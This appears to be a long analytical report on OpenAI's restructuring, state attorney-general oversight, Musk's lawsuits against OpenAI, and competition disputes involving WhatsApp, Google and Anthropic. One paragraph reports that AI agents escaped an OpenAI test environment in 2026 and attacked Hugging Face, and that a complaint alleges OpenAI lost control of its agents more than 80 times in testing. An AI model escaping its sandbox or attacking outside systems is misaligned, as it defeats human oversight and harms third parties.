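The objectors won on control, the point they had argued hardest, but lost most of the money. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics still thought the deal was "full of holes". The safety condition matters a great deal because OpenAI's mission no longer mentions safety. A scholar of nonprofits writing in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission on its 2024 tax form.

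California's agreement also lets the attorney general monitor the company. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its shares, and the attorney general can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers must be available for quarterly meetings, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. The agreement ends only if both sides consent. However, the notice period does not give the attorney general a veto, and the company's own compliance officer helps train directors who sit on both boards on their conflicting duties.

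The arrangement had its first serious test in 2026. In July, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas largely with public material, about a year after the company promised the same office timely information. It also alleges that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major laboratory has this problem and that the suit singles it out. Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also have used against a company with no nonprofit.

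### Whose pressure counted

Both states were examining OpenAI's restructuring before Meta wrote on 12 December 2024. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her inquiry on 9 October, after news reports of the plan. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sent OpenAI detailed questions on 6 December, citing the clause that dedicates OpenAI's assets to charity. Public Citizen had been writing to both states since OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

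Taylor attributed the May 2025 change of plan to civic leaders and to talks with the two attorneys general. Delaware credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Neither account is neutral, since Taylor was unlikely to credit a competitor and officials tend to credit themselves. But the outcome fits both accounts. Meta had asked for the conversion to be blocked, whereas the states allowed a restructuring that kept the nonprofit in control, as the former employees and experts had proposed.

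Musk probably had more influence than Meta. His lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to choose a structure it could defend in court, and it gave the twelve former employees a case in which to file their brief. His bid put a public price on the nonprofit's control. The petitioners cited that price, while OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a sham. He also paid to bring out evidence at trial that others could use for free. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups used that evidence to ask Bonta to reopen the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

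Some conditions came from Bonta himself. Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he pressed Altman about children's safety in September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. The agreement has a clause on reducing risks to teenagers and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California. Bonta counted the headquarters commitment among his successes in a statement published by the California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

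### OpenAI's complaint about Musk and Zuckerberg

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before jury selection in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote to the same two officials. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, asked them to consider investigating "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. He listed an attempt to merge the nonprofit with Tesla, the takeover bid and the lawsuit itself. Kwon wrote that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion from the Foundation and that this would cripple it. US law generally protects requests like this one and Meta's, even when the company making them hopes to profit.

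According to Varghese, Kwon wrote that Musk's court filings suggested the two offices had not investigated properly and had "merely relied on promises" from OpenAI, which gave the officials their own reason to be annoyed with Musk. California's agreement partly supports Musk, because it records that the attorney general was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. However, Bonta also described a robust investigation lasting a year and a half.

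The evidence against Musk came mostly from a New Yorker article published that day. According to Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’*, the magazine reported that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, were circulating dozens of pages of research on Altman. The material covered shell companies, associates' contact details and interviews about a purported sex worker. One intermediary claimed that someone was tracking Altman's flights. The passage does not mention Meta.

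Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that Kwon also alleged collusion between Musk and Zuckerberg. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a coordinated effort to undermine a competitor. The best evidence is an exchange of texts from 3 February 2025, which became public in March 2026. Zuckerberg offered to help DOGE, Musk's government cost-cutting project. Musk then asked if he was "open to the idea of bidding on the OpenAI IP" (intellectual property), and Zuckerberg suggested talking live. The court filings do not show whether they did, according to Particle's *Unsealed Texts Show Musk Asked Zuckerberg to Join OpenAI IP Bid*.

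An earlier OpenAI filing weakens the claim. In August 2025, OpenAI told the court that Musk had named Zuckerberg as someone he had spoken to about financing the bid, but that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent or taken part (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid*, 2025). Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, drew attention to that passage at the time. Meta also asked the judge to deny OpenAI's request for its documents, arguing that Meta's communications about the restructuring were irrelevant to the case (CTV News). The texts show that Musk invited Zuckerberg to join him and that Zuckerberg did not immediately refuse, but they do not link Zuckerberg to the research on Altman. Meta had publicly backed Musk's lawsuit seven weeks before the texts, so a shared interest in stopping OpenAI is enough to explain most of what the two companies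 did.

Representatives for Musk and Meta did not immediately answer questions about the letter, and Bonta's office said only that it was reviewing it. No public action seems to have followed in California. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced a subpoena to OpenAI, lists Bonta's work on AI. The list includes an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's Grok but not OpenAI's complaint.

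### Both letters under the three tests

Neither Meta nor OpenAI asked for anything that would burden it. Meta had no nonprofit to convert, and an investigation of Musk would have required little from OpenAI beyond lawyers' time. The letters themselves are therefore not evidence that either company was sincere.

OpenAI's view of the attorney general's role changed with its interests. In May 2025, its lawyers were defending it before Bonta and reserved arguments about how far his authority extended. By April 2026, he had approved its structure, and OpenAI was asking him to use his powers to protect that structure from Musk. Meta's position has not been tested by a similar change of interest, because Meta has competed with OpenAI throughout.

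Meta had never been a charity, so it could not break the rule it accused OpenAI of breaking. But its choice of Musk to represent the public looks worse in hindsight, because within two months he was asking Meta's chief executive to help him buy the assets in question. OpenAI does badly by the standard its lawyers applied in 2025, when they tried to discredit the nonprofits' arguments by noting that these "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall", since a year later OpenAI was the competitor that stood to gain. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI's rivals "spurn any responsibility for safety", seven months before California sued OpenAI over its own safety practices. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

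The letters differ in how easily an official could check their claims. Meta based its argument on OpenAI's articles of incorporation and announced plans, which Bonta's staff could check without trusting Meta. OpenAI's charge of collusion depends on what two men may have discussed in private, and only an investigation with subpoenas could confirm or disprove it.

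## Lawsuits between rival developers

A company can sue a rival without waiting for an attorney general to act. Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024, and by December 2026, disputes among his companies, OpenAI and Apple had led to four federal lawsuits. Only *Musk v. Altman*, the oldest, challenged a rival's ownership and leadership. The others concern trade secrets and access to iPhone users.

### What Musk accused OpenAI of

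Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, claiming that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" with him. He withdrew the case in June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to a later court filing by OpenAI (2025). In August he sued again in federal court. By November his complaint contained 26 claims, including fraud, false advertising, antitrust violations and racketeering. xAI had joined him as a plaintiff, and Microsoft and Attorney General Bonta had become defendants. Musk listed Bonta only because Bonta had not yet answered Musk's request that he join as a plaintiff.

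Two of these claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial. Breach of charitable trust means using assets for something other than the charitable purpose for which donors gave them. To win that claim, Musk had to show that his gifts carried a binding purpose, that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned it, and that he had sued in time. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else, and a plaintiff can claim it even without a contract.

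Musk had no contract or gift document that set conditions on his money, so he relied on emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But other emails suggested that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed.

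Musk had asked the judge to halt OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. She refused in March 2025 but accepted, for that stage of the case, that a donor can sue over the use of a gift. A competitor that had never given OpenAI anything could not have sued on that basis. She dismissed a related claim about self-dealing by OpenAI's directors, because California law reserves it for the attorney general, current insiders and people the attorney general authorises.

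The judge also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit company. She therefore offered a quick trial on the charity claim and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025).

Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, listed the orders he would seek if he won:

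- OpenAI would have to honour its founding commitments to safety and open research, under the court's continuing supervision.
- Altman would leave the nonprofit's board, and both he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lose their posts in the business.
- Altman and Brockman would hand the charity their shares and other personal gains from the business.
- Microsoft and other investors would return their "ill-gotten gains" to the charity.
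- The court would undo the restructuring of October 2025.

Press estimates of the money at stake ranged from $134 billion (Fortune, 2026) to $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even the lower figure was about 3,500 times what Musk had donated. He said he would take none of the money, and under the new list it would have gone to OpenAI's Foundation. One day earlier, OpenAI had complained to the two attorneys general that he wanted more than $100 billion from the Foundation.

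Giving up the money is some evidence that Musk was sincere. But the other orders would have removed a competitor's two top executives and cancelled the legal form its investors had insisted on, without burdening his own companies. He also does not accept the same limits at SpaceX, where no charity oversees him.

### OpenAI's defence and the $97 billion bid

OpenAI denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk objected only after he had failed to get control of the company and had started a rival. In the 2017 talks about creating a for-profit arm, Musk demanded to be chief executive, own most of the shares and control the board. He later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. According to OpenAI, he knew in advance about the for-profit subsidiary it created in 2019, turned down an offer of shares and raised no objection. In March 2023 he quietly incorporated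 xAI. A few weeks later his lawyer asked to see OpenAI's confidential documents, describing Musk as a worried former donor without mentioning xAI.

OpenAI could support its account of 2017 with Musk's own emails, in which he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Its account of his motives in 2023 rests mostly on timing. In any case, a competitor can sue a charity, and a charity that misuses gifts does wrong whoever complains. OpenAI's argument mattered because it weakened Musk as a witness and gave the jury a possible reason for his delay.

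On 10 February 2025, Musk's lawyer offered $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, six days after the hearing on Musk's request to halt the restructuring. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, many of whom also owned stakes in Musk's other companies. OpenAI's board rejected the offer unanimously four days later, and in April the company filed counterclaims in which it called the bid a sham.

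OpenAI's evidence was mixed. Musk's lawyer had given the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board, the letter contained no proof of financing, and no investor had examined OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI also interpreted the price as a joke about a character in one of Musk's favourite science-fiction series. The most damaging evidence came from Ron Baron, a backer who had committed only $5 million. He suggested on television that the purpose of the bid was to obtain "discovery", meaning legal access to an opponent's documents, and to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

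OpenAI accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition under California law and of interfering with its relationships with investors, staff and customers. It asked for damages and an order against further attacks. Musk tried to have the counterclaims dismissed or postponed, but the judge let them proceed in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. The counterclaims were not part of the 2026 trial and remain unresolved.

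One of OpenAI's complaints fits badly with its status as a charity. Its lawyers objected that the bid was an attempt to raise the minimum value of the nonprofit's stake, which OpenAI might have to calculate before restructuring. A higher value would have given more of the business to the nonprofit, which was one of the three OpenAI entities bringing the counterclaims, and left less for investors and employees.

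The bid also hurt Musk's case. He was asking a court to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets to a for-profit company while offering to buy those assets for a group that included a for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers noted that this undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

### The trial and the verdict

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026, after the judge agreed to Musk's request to narrow the trial to two claims. Over three weeks, jurors heard from witnesses including Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The public could listen live from 4 May, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's notice, *Musk v. Altman trial*.

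Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped giving money when they refused, and left OpenAI for dead, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Following the verdict form, they stopped there and did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft had helped. The jury was only advisory because both claims belong to equity, a branch of law in which judges decide. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict that day and confirmed it in a written order on 20 May.

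Each claim had its own cut-off date, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* lists the dates.

| Claim | Against | When Musk filed it | Cut-off for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 2024 | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | August 2024 | August 2022 |
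| Helping OpenAI to breach the trust | Microsoft | November 2024 | November 2021 |

Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits, or at least that he did not know about it until then. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. The two sides also disagreed about whether the caps had been removed. OpenAI had told the court in April 2025 that they were still in place. Before the trial, the judge had twice refused to end the case for being filed too late, because that question depended on disputed facts.

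William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the verdict was substantive and that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". It was more than a technicality, because the jury made a finding about what had happened and when. But Savitt's account went beyond the verdict, because the jury did not say why Musk had waited or endorse Savitt's description of OpenAI as a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization".

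### What is left of Musk's case

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over, and the claims the judge had put on hold were still open. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so he could appeal at once. By autumn 2026, when Mondaq published *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the court records, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

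An appeal would be difficult even then, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The remaining claims are mainly about competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals, giving Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and making Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. They also allege false advertising. Musk seems to be the only private litigant to have brought a broad antitrust challenge to the alliances between AI developers and large technology companies, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026).

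Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI got investors to agree not to fund xAI shows how hard it will be for him to win. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some boycotts as illegal without studying their effects, but only if companies at the same level of the market agreed to take part. In 2025 xAI's evidence for the claim was three newspaper articles, and it admitted that it could not get a statement from any investor. By then it had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from investors in OpenAI.

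At the hearing, the judge ordered Altman to answer the accusation under oath, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. Altman swore that nobody had told investors to avoid rivals as a condition of investing in OpenAI. However, investors who received confidential information would lose access to it if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. The judge thought this rule might have a legitimate purpose, since an investor involved in both companies could pass on secrets.

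In June 2026 the judge again doubted that the antitrust claims could succeed, citing "fierce competition" in AI. She did not dismiss them because neither side had argued the issue fully, and she asked for new written arguments. Her doubt is a serious problem for Musk because antitrust law protects competition, not individual competitors. Metz and Rocha report in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that OpenAI now faces much stronger rivals in Anthropic and Google than it did in the first three years after ChatGPT's release. Musk could reply that competition would be even stronger without OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, but he would need evidence of what the market would have looked like without them.

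On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle everything still in dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims. If mediation fails, Proctor will become a special master, a court-appointed official who helps a judge manage a complicated case. Musk and xAI formally denied the counterclaims on 10 August. No settlement had become public by early December, but the companies can still make deals. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI agreed on 2 December to keep supplying models to Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool, after earlier planning to cut it off.

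### The other three lawsuits

xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that it had hired xAI's engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information with them. The complaint centred on a former engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On 15 June she dismissed the new version for good, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports. Lin found that it relied on speculation and at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under federal trade-secrets law. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

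The case against Apple and OpenAI in Texas has gone further. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss it in November 2025, without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). Musk's companies permanently dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 under a confidential settlement. OpenAI is now the only defendant, and a jury trial is due to start on 15 March 2027 and last three or four days, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

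The main dispute is whether Apple was free to offer other chatbots when it built ChatGPT into the iPhone. OpenAI says it was, and has asked Pittman to rule in its favour without a trial. Musk's companies told him in October that this is a factual question for the jury (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*).

OpenAI wanted to see Apple's settlement because its terms might help show that Apple could do business with competitors, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. If Apple had promised Grok a place on the iPhone, for example, it would be harder to argue that OpenAI had locked rivals out. Pittman refused the request, finding the settlement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

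Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets on 9 July 2026, while the two were still co-defendants in the Texas case brought by Musk's companies. Two months later, Apple settled that case, leaving OpenAI to defend it alone.

### What a losing lawsuit can still achieve

Musk has not won a final ruling against OpenAI in any of these cases. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune wrote during the trial that he had long assumed "the lawsuit itself was the whole point". Most of the legal analysts he followed thought Musk's case was weak.

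Even a small chance of winning can justify the expense of a lawsuit when the stakes are high. If the plaintiff had won this case, OpenAI would have lost its leaders and its new legal form.

In the United States, a company that is sued usually pays its own lawyers even if it wins. OpenAI spent more than $1 million on the trade-secrets case, which never reached a trial. It asked the court to make xAI pay, but the judge refused on 30 September 2026 because xAI's claims had fallen short but were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). A company can therefore sue a rival on weak grounds with little risk of paying the rival's costs, as long as the claims are not baseless. Antitrust law has a similar exception for sham lawsuits.

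A million dollars is a small sum for OpenAI. The effect on its financing could have been much larger, since Musk's case lasted 21 months and threatened to undo the restructuring that investors had made a condition of their funding. But any damage is hard to find. OpenAI was worth $157 billion when Musk expanded his complaint in November 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives its value at the time of the verdict as $852 billion. OpenAI also completed the restructuring while the case was pending.

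The case may have delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing. According to Metz and Rocha, the verdict removed one obstacle to selling shares to the public, but by early December SpaceX and Anthropic had both listed and OpenAI had not. Musk's lawsuit cannot be the only cause of the delay, because OpenAI also faces copyright and wrongful-death suits and stronger competition.

The clearest result was disclosure. Bonta had relied on what OpenAI told him, whereas Musk's lawyers could check its account against internal documents. At least three facts about OpenAI's governance became public through the case:

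- Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, or roughly 3.5% of the company. This matters because he helped to run a charity that began with a promise not to enrich its founders.
- Musk's lawyers obtained a private journal in which Brockman had written, in the early years, that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. The entry does not prove that a legal trust existed, but it shows that at least one founder thought they owed Musk something.
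- Altman's sworn statement revealed that some investors who backed a competitor would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information. Outsiders had previously known about the arrangement only from press reports, which described it as a demand not to fund rivals.

Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley also testified under oath about the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023. Peter Molk, a law professor at the University of Florida, said that what came out at trial could give the attorneys general a reason to look at OpenAI's structure again.

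Disclosure can also embarrass the plaintiff. The case exposed Musk's texts asking Zuckerberg to join his bid, and OpenAI quoted his explanation that he needed most of the shares in 2017 because he required $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

The lawsuit also burdened groups that were not parties to it. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to several nonprofits that had criticised the company's restructuring. One was Encode, a small AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to halt the restructuring. Encode was also campaigning for SB 53, an AI safety bill then before California's legislature.

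Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served a subpoena at his home. He said that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that it was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also received a subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists. He also said that Musk had not funded the group's work.

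OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied publicly that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funders. He said that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the opposition, and that anyone who steps into a lawsuit should expect a subpoena. But Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote that the episode did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

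Kwon's question about funding was reasonable, because secret support from Musk would have strengthened OpenAI's claim that he was running a campaign against it. But a list of donors and any messages with Musk's staff would have answered it. Private conversations with legislators about a safety bill had little to do with whether Musk had made a sham bid or sued too late. Such requests are also harder on small nonprofits. Meta had lawyers to fight OpenAI's request for its documents, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find the money for a lawyer or hand over its messages.

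## Control of platforms, models and supply

A company that controls something its rival needs can act against it within weeks by changing its terms or ending a contract, while a lawsuit can take years to have an effect. The rival then has to get a court or competition agency to reverse the decision. Platform companies can do this to chatbots that need their products to reach users, and model makers can do it to companies that build products on their models. Musk's companies took their complaint about ChatGPT's place on the iPhone to a court, but competition agencies have handled the largest of these disputes. Agencies can demand internal documents and sometimes act before a case is over.

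### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people in most countries could message ChatGPT in Meta's messaging app, WhatsApp, by adding it as a contact. OpenAI connected ChatGPT in December 2024 through the WhatsApp Business API, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. About 50 million people used it there, according to *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026). Microsoft's Copilot was also on WhatsApp, as were assistants from start-ups, such as Luzia from Spain and Poke from California.

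On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar AI providers from using the WhatsApp interface if AI was the main thing they offered, and Meta alone would decide whether it was. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to existing chatbots. Other businesses could still use AI for tasks such as taking restaurant orders. Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, which it had built into WhatsApp in March 2025, remained available there.

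Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp, and it widened the case to cover the new terms. According to the decision it adopted on 22 December (Italian Competition Authority (2025)), Meta said that it had designed the interface for businesses to reach their customers, and that general-purpose chatbots strained its systems even at low levels of use. Meta said it had identified fewer than ten affected accounts out of about 600,000 in the EU. It also called WhatsApp a marginal channel for chatbots, given that Gemini comes with Android phones, which 24 to 26 million Italians own, and that Italians were downloading the ChatGPT app 981,000 times a month.

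In April 2025 Meta gave investors a different account of WhatsApp, saying that people used Meta AI more there than on any of its other apps. In Italy, more than half of all interactions with Meta AI took place on WhatsApp. Zuckerberg said that Meta would build up the number of users before seeking revenue, and he expected people to find it harder to leave a chatbot once it knew them. If he is right, a year or two as the only assistant in WhatsApp could be very valuable to Meta.

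OpenAI also had strategic reasons to be on WhatsApp. An internal document from June 2025 described its WhatsApp service as partly "defensive", a way to counter Meta's advantage in distribution. OpenAI told the authority that it had offered Meta staff and money to cover the cost of supporting ChatGPT, and that Meta had replied that the issue was strategic priorities. OpenAI also said that most of ChatGPT's WhatsApp users had never used ChatGPT before, and that few moved to its app when it encouraged them to.

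Luzia's owner had stronger evidence of harm. Luzia's monthly users fell by 50 to 60% when the company tried to move them from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024. OpenAI already had the world's most popular chatbot and could survive without WhatsApp, but Poke was designed to work only inside messaging apps.

The authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy. It found that Meta had produced no real evidence of a technical problem, and that the same systems would go on carrying Meta AI and every other company's automated messages. Rival chatbots sent less than 1% of the 150 billion messages that pass through WhatsApp each day. This figure understates their share of the traffic at issue, because Meta's complaint was about the business interface, which carries only part of those messages. But Meta could have set limits or charged for heavy use, and it had ignored offers to share the cost.

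The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case in December 2025 for the other countries. After it warned Meta in February 2026 that it might intervene, Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp in March for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was so high that access "remains, in practice, blocked". Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered a free month in May.

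On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. The order is provisional (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The Commission can issue such an order only if it finds an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had done so only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Half of the complainants were American AI companies, according to Ribera.

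Meta replied that small businesses would be subsidising some of the world's largest companies. A bakery in France that paid to take croissant orders would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI", its spokesman said, according to Newswav's *EU warns Meta WhatsApp AI fee breaches antitrust rules, orders rollback*. The complaint has some merit. Before November 2024 Meta charged chatbots for conversations, and Luzia grew quickly even as its monthly bill rose from about $5,000 to more than $1 million in little over a year. A fee doesn't have to shut rivals out, so the dispute is about its size. Free access gives start-ups more than they need to compete, but it means the Commission doesn't have to set a price while it investigates.

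Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta said it would appeal. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission has since published its full decision, in which it rejects Meta's arguments that chatbots did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access. The main investigation is still open and has no deadline.

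Meta was easier to challenge because it had already allowed rival chatbots on WhatsApp. When a dominant company refuses access from the start, EU law generally treats the refusal as an abuse only if competitors cannot do without that access. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given. This protects companies that have built a business on a platform, but it also gives platform owners a reason not to open their platforms at all.

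### OpenAI and the search case against Google

OpenAI was a witness in the US government's case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. At a hearing on remedies in April 2025, the Justice Department called Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, to testify.

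Turley testified that ChatGPT needed reliable search results and had experienced quality problems with its existing supplier. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search technology in July 2024, and Google refused the following month. Turley supported making Google share search data, which he said would help OpenAI improve ChatGPT faster. He also said OpenAI would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser if the court forced Google to sell it.

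OpenAI stood to gain from the remedies it supported, since ChatGPT competes with both Google's search engine and Gemini. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that the proposed data sharing would amount to a "de facto divestiture" of search, because competitors could use the data to reverse-engineer Google's technology. Google also cited ChatGPT's rapid growth as evidence that new companies could compete without help.

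To protect its ties to Google, Anthropic opposed a Justice Department proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In February 2025 Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department dropped the proposal the next month, saying it could have unintended consequences.

Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025 and wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI products, so his order covers the Gemini app as well as Search, Chrome and Google Assistant. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute any of them. It can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't require the phone maker to keep ChatGPT off the device. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users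 interact with its results, and sell them search results for a limited period.

In the Google search antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban its payments for default placement. One reason was that AI companies, with their enormous funding, were already better placed to challenge Google than traditional search engines had been. OpenAI's success therefore weakened the case for the strongest remedies. The ruling also gave OpenAI a chance to obtain data that Google had refused to sell it, and in October 2025 OpenAI released its own browser. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

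The court could impose these terms on Google because it had found that Google broke the law. American law otherwise rarely requires a company to deal with its rivals. The main exception can apply when a company ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement with a competitor, and the Supreme Court treated that exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) as close to the outer limit of antitrust liability. Model makers therefore have wide freedom to choose their customers.

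### When a model maker stops supplying a rival

Anthropic used that freedom twice in the summer of 2025. In June it cut off most of the access to Claude it had given Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

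Kaplan gave an openly commercial reason for the cut-off, that OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf. AI Central's newsletter article *Access Revoked* instead attributes it to Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing AI systems. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and licensed Windsurf's technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Claude then returned to Windsurf's product.

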